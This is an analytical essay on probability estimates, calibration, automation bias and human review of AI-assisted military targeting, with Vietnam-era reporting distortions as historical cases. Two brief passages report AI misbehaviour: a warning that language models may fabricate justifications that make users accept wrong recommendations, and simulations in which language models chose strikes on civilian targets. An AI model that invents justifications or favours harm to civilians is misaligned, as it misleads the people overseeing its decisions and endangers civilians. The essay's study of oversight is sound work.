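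Analysts have often confused probability with confidence. The National Intelligence University lists the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgments in the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election used none of the probability terms that the document defined. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader could not tell whether the agencies disagreed about how likely this was or about how good the evidence was.

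Directive 203 covers intelligence analysis, not a military staff's estimate of its own plan. US planning manuals have told officers to find the course of action with the best chance of success, but not necessarily to estimate that chance. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success", though that prospect could still have been poor.

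### Ten advisers and one decision

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to act on evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. At one meeting, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance as high as 95%. Most advisers said about 80%, the CIA's Michael Morell said 60%, and some said as low as 40% or 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that he concluded the odds were about 50/50.

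"Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability" argues that President Obama should have averaged his advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, rather than treating the odds as even. If one adviser says 40%, another says 80%, and the president has no reason to believe either over the other, he should act on 60%, because anything lower gives the pessimist extra weight. If the higher estimate is twice as credible, the figure becomes 67%. The estimates Obama heard included 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, which average 69%. The lowest came from a "red team" assigned to argue the skeptical case, and the other three average 78%. A president who fears a failed raid can require a higher probability before ordering one, but lowering the estimate itself confuses how likely failure is with how bad it would be.

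Averaging advisers' estimates works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both at first think a country has a 5% chance of attacking its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst. If the two facts are independent evidence, the combined chance is about 84%.

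Kay rejects this account of Obama's thinking in *The Point Of Probabilities*. He cites Obama's later remark that the meeting had produced "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and doubts that "50/50" was an estimate of the odds. He suggests it may have meant that nobody knew. This is plausible, but Obama still had to decide whether the evidence justified a raid. Using an average instead of 50% would have changed his decision only if the minimum chance he required was between 50% and 69%. He ordered the raid and bin Laden was there, but that doesn't show whose estimate was best.

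For a decision that can wait, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose defining confidence more usefully, as how far new information might move the estimate. If the planners of the radar strike may have misjudged the enemy's defenses, they could report that another reconnaissance flight would move their estimate from 80% to either 95% or 20%. The commander could then see what might be gained by waiting, which the label "low confidence" only suggests.

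### Testing the charge of false precision

Many intelligence professionals dislike numerical probabilities because they make estimates seem more rigorous than the evidence justifies. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubted that an analyst who says 70% instead of 60% is expressing anything more than a stronger gut feeling. In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood.

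Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts consistently made them less accurate, which should not happen if Lowenthal is right that the difference is empty. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions about matters such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. They rounded the numerical forecasts to the categories that analysts use, including the seven bands for probability words and the three confidence levels. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule.

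Reporting probabilities in seven bands loses little accuracy on average. If a forecaster is well calibrated, replacing a probability p with a rounded value q worsens the expected Brier score by (p − q)². Rounding 60% to 67.5%, the middle of the "likely" band, adds only 0.006. The increase is 0.04 if the analyst writes only "we believe", which might mean anything above 50%, and the reader takes it as 75% when the forecast was 95%. Even a small rounding error can matter to a commander who requires a probability of at least 70%.

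*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information. This is strong evidence against critics' concern that numbers create an illusion of rigor, making decision makers more willing to support risky proposals and less likely to see a need for further information. The added caution is not always an advantage, since waiting has its own risks.

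The same experiments partly supported the critics. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task.

### How overconfident officials are

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest public test of officials' own estimates. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners at four defense colleges and schools. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about present facts, and some were forecasts.

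The officials made 63,130 judgments. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence more than canceled out the benefit.

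Answering in words instead of numbers did not help. Some officials had to use the intelligence agencies' verbal terms, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two averages added up to 110% instead of 100%. A staff could guard against this by asking one officer how likely a plan is to succeed and another how likely it is to fail.

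Brief training improved participants' scores. Friedman had 689 randomly chosen participants spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.291 for 643 participants who did not read it. This is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, though the trained group still did worse than someone answering 50% every time.

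The officials answered the survey quickly, and they may do better when they have time and colleagues to consult. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. But a commander with minutes to decide may also have to rely on intuition.

The two bodies of evidence are consistent, because whether a number is falsely precise depends on the record of whoever produced it. Precision is valuable when the person estimating is reasonably well calibrated, as many of the tournament forecasters were. The difference between 85% and 90% carried very little information when it came from the officials in the 2025 study, who would have done much better to say 60% than 90%.

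### When the estimate comes from software

An analyst who writes "80.3%" will probably have to defend the last digit, but software can print it automatically, even when random sampling in the simulation could have moved the figure by two or three points. Rounding to "about 80%" removes the false precision but does not correct any overconfidence in the estimate.

A more serious problem is that the number comes without an analyst's statement of confidence. An analyst who doubts a source can lower their stated confidence and explain why. The control system in mosaic warfare calculates from the commander's estimate of the enemy, and could produce the same 80% whether that estimate came from this morning's photographs or a month-old rumor. Someone on the staff would have to supply what Directive 203 expects of an analyst: the source and age of the main inputs, the assumptions that matter most,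 and what new information would change the result. They should also report how often the software's earlier estimates came true.

Running several models does not replace that work, because models that use the same intelligence report share its errors. If one model has only radar data and another has only intercepted messages, averaging their estimates may understate the combined evidence, as it did for the two analysts predicting an attack.

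The experiments on numerical estimates concerned analysts' judgments, so they do not settle how commanders would react to a machine-generated figure. Commanders might become more cautious, as the participants did, or they might defer to the machine.

### Ranges, frequencies and pictures

A staff could describe an uncertain estimate in several ways, of which a range is the most familiar. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that, for a choice between acting and not acting, "between 40% and 80%" is no different from "60%" unless some values in the range are more plausible than others. This is correct for a single strike, but not for many strikes that depend on the same uncertain fact, because those may fail together. The senior commander therefore needs to see the range, even if the officer approving one strike does not.

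A range such as "65% to 85%" needs a label, because it could refer to the software's past errors, the disagreement between models or the effect of different assumptions about the enemy.

Frequencies, such as "eight times in ten", make it natural to ask "ten of what?" "Of 50 similar strikes that the software rated near 80%, 37 succeeded" gives the commander the software's track record and the number of strikes it is based on. "The strike succeeded in 800 of 1,000 runs" counts only simulated strikes, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for real ones.

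**Graphs** are most useful for showing outcomes that an average hides. ODNI encourages analysts to use visuals where they convey information better than text, and holds them to the same standards as the writing. A bar chart of the probability of each possible death toll would show whether "2 civilian deaths expected" means a few deaths in almost every strike or many deaths in a rare few. It would not show whether the analyst had overlooked people, such as a family in the basement.

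In a WUSF (2014) broadcast about the bin Laden decision, Friedman said that the clearest approach would have been to give the president one likelihood, based on a weighted average of the advisers' views, and to state separately how much confidence they had in it. For the radar strike, with invented figures, a staff might write:

> The strike has about a 75% chance of keeping the radar off the air for six hours. The software calculated 80%, but only 37 of the last 50 similar strikes that it rated near 80% succeeded. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because the latest images of the air defenses are four days old. A reconnaissance flight would take two hours and would probably raise the estimate to about 90%, with a one-in-five chance of lowering it to about 20% instead. We expect no civilian deaths if the building next door is empty. There is about a one-in-ten chance that families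 are sheltering there, in which case about 20 people could die.

The original label, "80% chance of success, 5% losses, 2 civilian deaths expected", is much quicker to read than the longer version. A commander with one minute may read only the first sentence of the longer version, so that sentence has to contain the corrected figure and the definition of success. With ten minutes, the commander could also ask whether the radar can wait two hours and whether anyone can check the building.

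## Whether commanders can question an estimate

The staff listed the estimate's weaknesses in the longer report on the radar strike. A commander who receives only the original label has to ask about those weaknesses. Human approval protects against a bad estimate only if someone can answer the commander's questions before the decision is due.

### Five questions and the records behind them

| Question | What the software must record or compute |
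|---|---|
| What data does the estimate rest on, and how old are they? | The source and date of every input |
| Which assumption moves it most? | New estimates with assumptions changed, alone and in combination |
| How often were such estimates right before? | Every earlier estimate, including those for rejected plans, and what happened |
| Does this case resemble the ones behind the model? | How far this case lies from the nearest training cases |
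| What would make it wrong? | Conditions under which the plan fails, and a sign that would reveal each one |

The date of an observation matters most when the object can move. Suppose the enemy moves the radar at random times, once every two days on average. Four days after it was photographed, the chance that it is still in the same place is e^(−4/2), or about 14%. Software that stores only the radar's coordinates will plan as if it were certain to be there.

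Software can rerun the simulation with a stronger enemy, worse weather or fewer working drones to find the most important assumption. Changing one assumption at a time can miss the worst case. A plan might have a 70% chance of success if the enemy jams the radio links and 72% if the decoys fail, but only 25% if both happen. Twenty assumptions make 190 pairs, so the software should test every pair but show the commander only the few that most reduce the chance of success.

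Most units have too few cases to establish a reliable track record. If 37 of 50 similar strikes succeeded, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%. Someone must also decide which strikes count as similar, and a definition broad enough to supply the cases needed will include quite different targets.

Asking what would make an estimate wrong gives people something to look for. If the plan fails whenever the radar is a decoy, the staff can check whether trucks have been bringing fuel for its generator.

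Kuntz (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. A commander who asks about past accuracy or unfamiliar conditions may therefore get only a general assurance that the software passed its tests.

### What each tool can reveal

The most direct way for commanders to question an estimate is to change its inputs, and players in the mosaic wargames could already vary the enemy's strength. But this shows only how the model responds. If the programmers left out the effect of smoke, the estimate will not change when a commander adds smoke, and the plan will look more robust than it is.

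Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. For a plan rated 20 points above average, it might credit 12 points to clear weather and 8 to the number of drones. For an image, it highlights the pixels that contributed most to the label "launcher". In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained networks' parameters with random numbers and found that some widely used methods still highlighted much the same parts of the image. Even an accurate attribution won't expose a good decoy, because it will highlight the launch tube that the enemy copied.

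Commanders can question similar past cases more easily than a percentage. A commander who sees ten earlier strikes on the same kind of radar, four of them failures, can ask what went wrong in the four. But the software can match cases only on what it recorded, so two apartment blocks may look identical in the data when one is empty and the other is full of displaced families.

A second model helps if it fails for different reasons, but Ding's results suggest that language models from different companies often share errors. When models disagree, the commander still has to find out why. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three language models through 90 simulated crises. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are now old, but averaging could not resolve a difference like that. Part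 of the difference may be over how much harm is acceptable, which is for the commander to judge.

A House bill introduced in July 2026 would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would catch many software errors, but it would do little if both sources relied on the same outdated target file, which is one possible explanation for the school strike in Minab.

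Explanations can also make people trust bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were at tasks such as judging the tone of reviews. Explanations made them more likely to accept its advice whether or not it was right. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong ones from 70% to 90%. The user then accepts 16 more right recommendations and 4 more wrong ones. Language models can write fluent reasons on demand, and CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a research center at Georgetown University, warns that they may fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

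One promising remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People rated the most helpful designs lowest, so a supplier who relied on user satisfaction would probably remove them.

### Experiments with cadets and the public

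Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's output despite evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for algorithm aversion and automation bias. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background were prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those with the most background. A short introductory course might therefore leave officers more likely to trust an algorithm too much than no course at all, although the survey compared different people rather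 than training anyone.

In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had thought the result could go either way, since officers under pressure to act fast might rely more on software. Of 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 demographically similar members of the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

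Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but concede that they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain the result, because the public answered no later than mid-2023, and by 2025 most students had far more experience with chatbots. The cadets were also volunteers answering a hypothetical question in a survey that took about 12 minutes, under no threat of attack or pressure from a superior. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a tired targeting officer would respond after ten days of war.

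More reliable software may make automation bias worse. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to check the next one closely.

Working beside a machine may also change how people judge on their own. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preregistered experiment published in November, asked 300 novices to judge the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They made 100 judgments with feedback, practiced with predictions from a model that was about 94% accurate, and then judged new cells without it. All three groups saw the same model, but its predictions looked different:

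| What participants saw | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities that understated the model's accuracy | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities, often near 0% or 100% | 0.062 | Almost unchanged |
| Categories only | 0.067 | Almost unchanged |

The calibration error here is one component of the Brier score, and zero means perfect calibration. Accuracy rose from roughly 70% by about three or four percentage points in every group, so the first group's advantage came mainly from learning to be less certain. Someone who is right 70% of the time should be less confident than a model that is right 94% of the time.

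An officer who works for months with very accurate software might likewise keep too much confidence in unaided judgment, and then have to rely on that judgment when jamming cuts the link. Nobody has shown this with officers. The finding suggests that training software should not simply copy the operational display. It does not justify giving commanders understated probabilities during operations, when they need accurate figures to make decisions.

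### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures: an automated aid made an error, and the established practice was to favor the automated settings.

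In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

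The software already treated the lack of a reply to the query as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the query was not an independent check and the crew were counting the same evidence twice. The inquiry thought the Tornado's equipment for answering such queries had probably failed. Asking a headquarters with a wider view of the air traffic would have been a better check. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to relay messages by voice through another unit.

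Most of the five questions had damaging answers. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the specific threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent toward its base happened to fit them. The crew had trained on generic threats, not on recognizing false alarms. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Reclassification would have shown that the first classification was wrong, but the crew would have had to wait for it while a possible missile approached.

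The screen also did not show how rare real missiles were. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the war and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, making nearly a third of the total false.

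One minute was too short to discover any of this, but commanders could have examined the criteria, the training and the likely ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles before the war. A senior commander could then have ordered batteries not to fire on apparent anti-radiation missiles unless a second radar confirmed them. By giving that order, the commander would have accepted a risk to the crews, since a real missile might have hit them during the delay.

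### Human review at machine speed

Critics of military AI argue that human approval is becoming a formality. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) holds that speed and automation bias degrade the judgment that precautions for civilians depend on. Just Security points to reports that operators often treated the recommendations of Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of suspected combatants, as though they were human decisions. Kahn and colleagues dispute part of this account. They think early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, senior officers had already made the important decision, which confidence levels to accept, before operators reviewed any names.

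The same argument reached Congress on September 16, 2026, at a House hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The five listed witnesses came from advocacy groups, research organizations and a university, and none came from the Pentagon. The military says people remain in charge. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war with Iran, as writing in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could reduce hours or days of work to seconds.

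Both claims can be true, and the time available per target shows how meaningful the final decision is. An article in War on the Rocks reports that the campaign involved 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and cites a claim by Project Maven that targeting can now reach 5,000 a day. An Army corps once used Maven to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If 20 people spent 12-hour shifts only reviewing 5,000 targets, they would have less than three minutes for each.

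People who think meaningful review is possible want to set the review time for each target first, then choose a pace of strikes that allows it. Suppose a commander requires 30 minutes for any target near homes and five minutes for the rest, and one target in ten is near homes. Reviewing 5,000 targets would then take 625 hours, or about 52 officers each working one 12-hour shift. That is far fewer people than the 2003 staff. For planned strikes, then, a lack of review time is mostly the result of choices about staffing and tempo. A Patriot crew that could be killed within a minute doesn't have those choices and needs rules tested in advance.

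Besides time, officers would need training on cases where the software is wrong, and access to its record. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urges Congress to require enough time and information for genuine judgment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that ranks courses of action for a commander. A House version of the annual defense bill would require guidelines for such software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The July bill on autonomous weapons calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". An officer who approves 5,000 targets without reading them might satisfy that wording, which is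 why Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) objects that the answer cannot be reduced to "who clicks last".

### When overruling the model adds error

Some people worry more about humans interfering with good software. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee that advanced AI can sift large amounts of data faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites a related philosophical argument by Fritz (2024) that people should defer to decision-support systems under certain conditions.

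The standard cautionary example is the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

An example shows when overruling the software helps. The software flags 1,000 buildings as military and gives each a 90% probability. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, so 900 of the buildings are military and 100 are civilian. A fairly good officer reviews them all and rejects 70% of the civilian buildings but also 10% of the military ones. The right-hand columns show the same officer's results after the enemy has changed tactics and only 600 of the 1,000 are military.

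| | 900 military: follow software | 900 military: officer reviews | 600 military: follow software | 600 military: officer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian buildings approved | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| Military buildings rejected | 0 | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| Total errors | 100 | 120 | 400 | 180 |

While the software works well, the officer spares 70 civilian buildings but misses 90 military targets, so the total number of errors rises, as the advocates of deference predict. Review is still worthwhile if striking a civilian building is at least 1.3 times as bad as missing a military one (90 ÷ 70), and most commanders would surely put the ratio much higher. If fewer than 87.5% of the flagged buildings are military, the officer also reduces the total number of errors.

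The result depends on how well the officer can tell military buildings from civilian ones. In the first case, an officer without this ability who rejected 20% of the buildings on instinct would spare 20 civilian buildings but lose 180 military targets, and would make 260 errors in all.

An officer can also be justified in disagreeing with a calibrated estimate about a single building, because 90% is an average over all the buildings the software cannot distinguish. Suppose the officer learns that children arrive at one of them every morning, which is 20 times as likely at a civilian building as at a military one. The odds that the building is military fall from 9:1 to 9:20, a chance of about 31%. The officer should overrule the software, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

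Officers are most likely to know facts that the software lacks where the software is weakest. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that machine predictions get worse when data are sparse, biased or manipulated, which makes human judgment more important in war. People also judge badly in those conditions, as the *Vincennes* crew did. An officer who can name a fact that the software lacked has a much better reason to overrule it than one who merely distrusts its estimate.

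An army could test this by having officers record why whenever they overrule an estimate, and by later finding out what each building was, whether or not anyone struck it.

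## How reporting incentives corrupted the numbers in Vietnam

Any record of how past estimates turned out depends on the people who report the outcomes. If their promotions or resources are tied to those outcomes, their reports tend to drift toward what their superiors want to see. Suppose software gives each of 100 strikes an 80% chance of success, and 60 succeed. If commanders report half of the 40 failures as successes, the record shows 80 successes and the software looks well calibrated. If engineers then retrain the software on that record, it will continue to overestimate the chance of success.

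An officer can distort a report without telling an outright lie, by writing "destroyed" instead of "probably destroyed". Collecting more reports doesn't remove errors that come from ambition or fear, because they mostly go in the same direction, whereas careless mistakes go in both directions and may largely cancel out. People may also change what they do to improve the measure, for example by choosing easier targets.

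### Grading the hamlets

In Vietnam, the United States supported the South Vietnamese government against the communist insurgents known as the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army. The war had no clear front lines, so captured ground was a poor measure of progress. In late 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the CIA for a better way to measure pacification, the effort to secure the countryside and win its people over to the government. The result was the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which began in January 1967.

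*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes how more than 250 American district advisers each graded an average of 37 hamlets a month. They graded each hamlet from A to E on 18 indicators of security (such as Viet Cong attacks) and development (such as health, schools and the local economy). A computer then combined the 18 grades into an overall rating. An A hamlet was free of the Viet Cong and had resident officials, while the officials of an E hamlet slept elsewhere.

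Advisers had good reason to avoid lowering a hamlet's grade. One lieutenant downgraded several hamlets after the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, and colonels from corps headquarters summoned him to explain himself. Another officer who had reported a decline said "it may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet". General William Westmoreland, who led the US command in Vietnam, wrote in his notes in May 1967 that optimism had distorted reports since the war began. His headquarters nevertheless gave the press HES figures before confirming they were accurate.

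These accounts show that the pressure existed, but not how much it changed the grades. The Army commissioned a field test of the grades' reliability. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues sent Vietnamese students to interview 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The team turned the answers into ratings and compared them with the advisers' ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is the highest possible.

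| Advisers' ratings compared with those of | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | Not available | Not available |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the country as a whole and for areas down to the district, especially on security. But advisers and residents were within one letter grade of each other in 69% of hamlets, hardly better than the 67% that random pairing would have produced. The agreement between advisers and hamlet chiefs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 18 of the 40 advisers in the study named village and hamlet chiefs as a source. A chief who expected the Viet Cong to outlast the Americans could easily mislead both the adviser and the interviewer. The interviewers also could not visit the most dangerous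 hamlets.

The study found no sign that advisers inflated their ratings, because grades did not rise over the course of a tour. That check would miss an adviser who was too generous from the first month. Advisers were more optimistic than the analysts by more than a full grade in seven of 28 districts, and more pessimistic by that much in only one. However, they were no more optimistic than the other sources about security, the subject that had got the lieutenant into trouble. The field test therefore supports the charge of inflation less than the officers' stories do.

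### Moving the scoring into a computer

Doubts about the subjective grades led the United States to hire a defense consulting firm to design a more objective grading system. The military tested it in 1969 and began using its scores in 1970. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reconstructed the method from archived tapes and papers. Advisers and their staffs answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions, and a mainframe computer calculated the score, so they no longer chose the grades themselves. One question, listed in the study's *Data Appendix*, asks whether any households need help to subsist, with answers from "none" to "all or nearly all".

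The computer began by giving each grade from A to E an equal 20% chance. It then updated these chances with Bayes' rule, using a table of how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each grade. Suppose (with invented figures) that the answer "no attacks this month" is 90% likely in an A hamlet, 70% in a B, 50% in a C, 30% in a D and 10% in an E. That answer changes the chances of the five grades to 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. With A worth five points and E worth one, the average is 3.8, which rounds to 4, a B. If the adviser had reported an attack, the average would have been 2.2, which rounds to 2, a D.

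In this example, one false answer raises the grade from D to B, and the arithmetic does not detect it. A real score was harder to manipulate because it drew on many questions, which the computer sorted into 19 groups and combined by fixed rules. The weights were also classified, so advisers could not calculate which answer would raise a hamlet's grade, though they could still tell which answers looked better. Warnock (2019) recalls in *Bill Warnock's War Story # 6* that he had to complete his district's quarterly report during the North Vietnamese offensive of 1972, when he probably had more urgent work.

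The probabilities in the tables were also less objective than they looked. The designers surveyed officers in the field, whose answers varied widely, then discarded the most extreme figures and averaged the rest. They were therefore using Bayes' rule to combine advisers' reports with other officers' opinions about what such reports meant, and nobody had established how often secure hamlets reported attacks.

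Planners used the rounded scores, along with other information, to choose where to bomb, so a hamlet at 4.49 was more likely to be bombed than one at 4.51. Dell and Querubin found that falling just below a rounding threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, against an average of 28%. They estimate that an average amount of bombing, compared with none, made it 27 percentage points more likely that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad. Security then deteriorated, the score fell and more bombing followed. These estimates apply to hamlets near a threshold, but they show how bombing based on a low score can help to make a hamlet less secure.

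Later researchers have found the HES data useful despite these weaknesses. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, used them to test a theory of civil war and found, as the theory predicted, that killings of civilians depended on how far each side controlled the territory. Meaningless grades would probably not have produced that pattern, although part of it could come from how advisers filled in the forms. Dell and Querubin make a stronger case for the data, because separate military records and opinion surveys broadly agreed with the HES. The data seem good enough to compare large groups of hamlets, but that doesn't justify bombing a particular hamlet because of its score.

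### The body count and the crossover point

American commanders also counted enemy dead. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave Westmoreland the goal of wearing down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could replace them. The moment losses overtook replacements became known as the crossover point. After that, the enemy's army would shrink, and the United States could hope to reduce its part in the war.

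Commanders needed accurate figures for enemy losses and replacements to know whether they had reached the crossover point. Suppose the enemy replaces 8,000 fighters a month and American units report 10,000 enemy losses. On paper, the enemy's army shrinks by 24,000 fighters a year. But if 3,000 of the losses reported each month are civilians or were made up, the army grows by 12,000 a year. Because the crossover point depends on a small difference between two large numbers, a moderate exaggeration can make a losing campaign look successful.

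After a fight, often in thick jungle, units produced a body count by adding possible kills and estimates to the bodies they found. They sometimes counted the same body twice, and they also counted dead civilians as Viet Cong. In a 1970 Army study quoted in *Vietnam War body count controversy*, junior officers said their superiors had given them quotas and told them to recount until they had enough. The incentive could also affect whom soldiers killed. In an internal report from the same year, cited by Dell and Querubin, the Army's general counsel saw "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation that the emphasis on body counts led troops to break the rules protecting civilians.

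Commanders' careers were at stake too. Douglas Kinnard, an Army officer who later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," implying that they could be replaced (obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91*, 2013).

In 1974 Kinnard surveyed the 173 Army generals who had held major commands in Vietnam. *Post-War Truth Telling* (Jones, 2026) reports that 64% of them completed the questionnaire. Of these, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American killed, a misleading measure of progress. Even if every general who did not reply thought the counts were honest, about 39% of the whole group thought they were often inflated. *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*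 (History News Network) quotes one general who wrote that many commanders had filed false reports "to prevent their own relief". The survey does not show how wrong the counts were, but the generals had little to gain by discrediting figures from their own war.

Intelligence agencies in Washington and Saigon also disagreed about the other half of the calculation, the enemy's strength. In 1967, they produced different figures for the size of the enemy's forces and the number of soldiers arriving from the North. A major disagreement was over part-time village militia, whom CIA analysts wanted to count and Westmoreland's headquarters wanted to leave out. The choice affected the crossover point. If analysts leave out a militiaman while he is alive but soldiers add him to the body count when he dies, the enemy seems to be losing a larger share of its army than it is. In 1982, Westmoreland sued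 CBS over a documentary that, he said, implied he had conspired to distort intelligence on the enemy, but he dropped the suit before a verdict.

### The McNamara fallacy

In the early 1970s, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich described a pattern of reasoning he called the McNamara fallacy. People first measure whatever is easy to measure. They then disregard everything else, or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that what they cannot easily measure is unimportant, and finally that it doesn't exist.

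The early HES fits much of this description. Robert Komer, who ran the American side of pacification, said that pacification was essentially about converting people to the government's side, but the HES form left advisers little room to report whether that was happening. The military did not take the last step, however. Every month from March 1970, Vietnamese interviewers asked people in randomly chosen hamlets about their attitudes to the war and the government.

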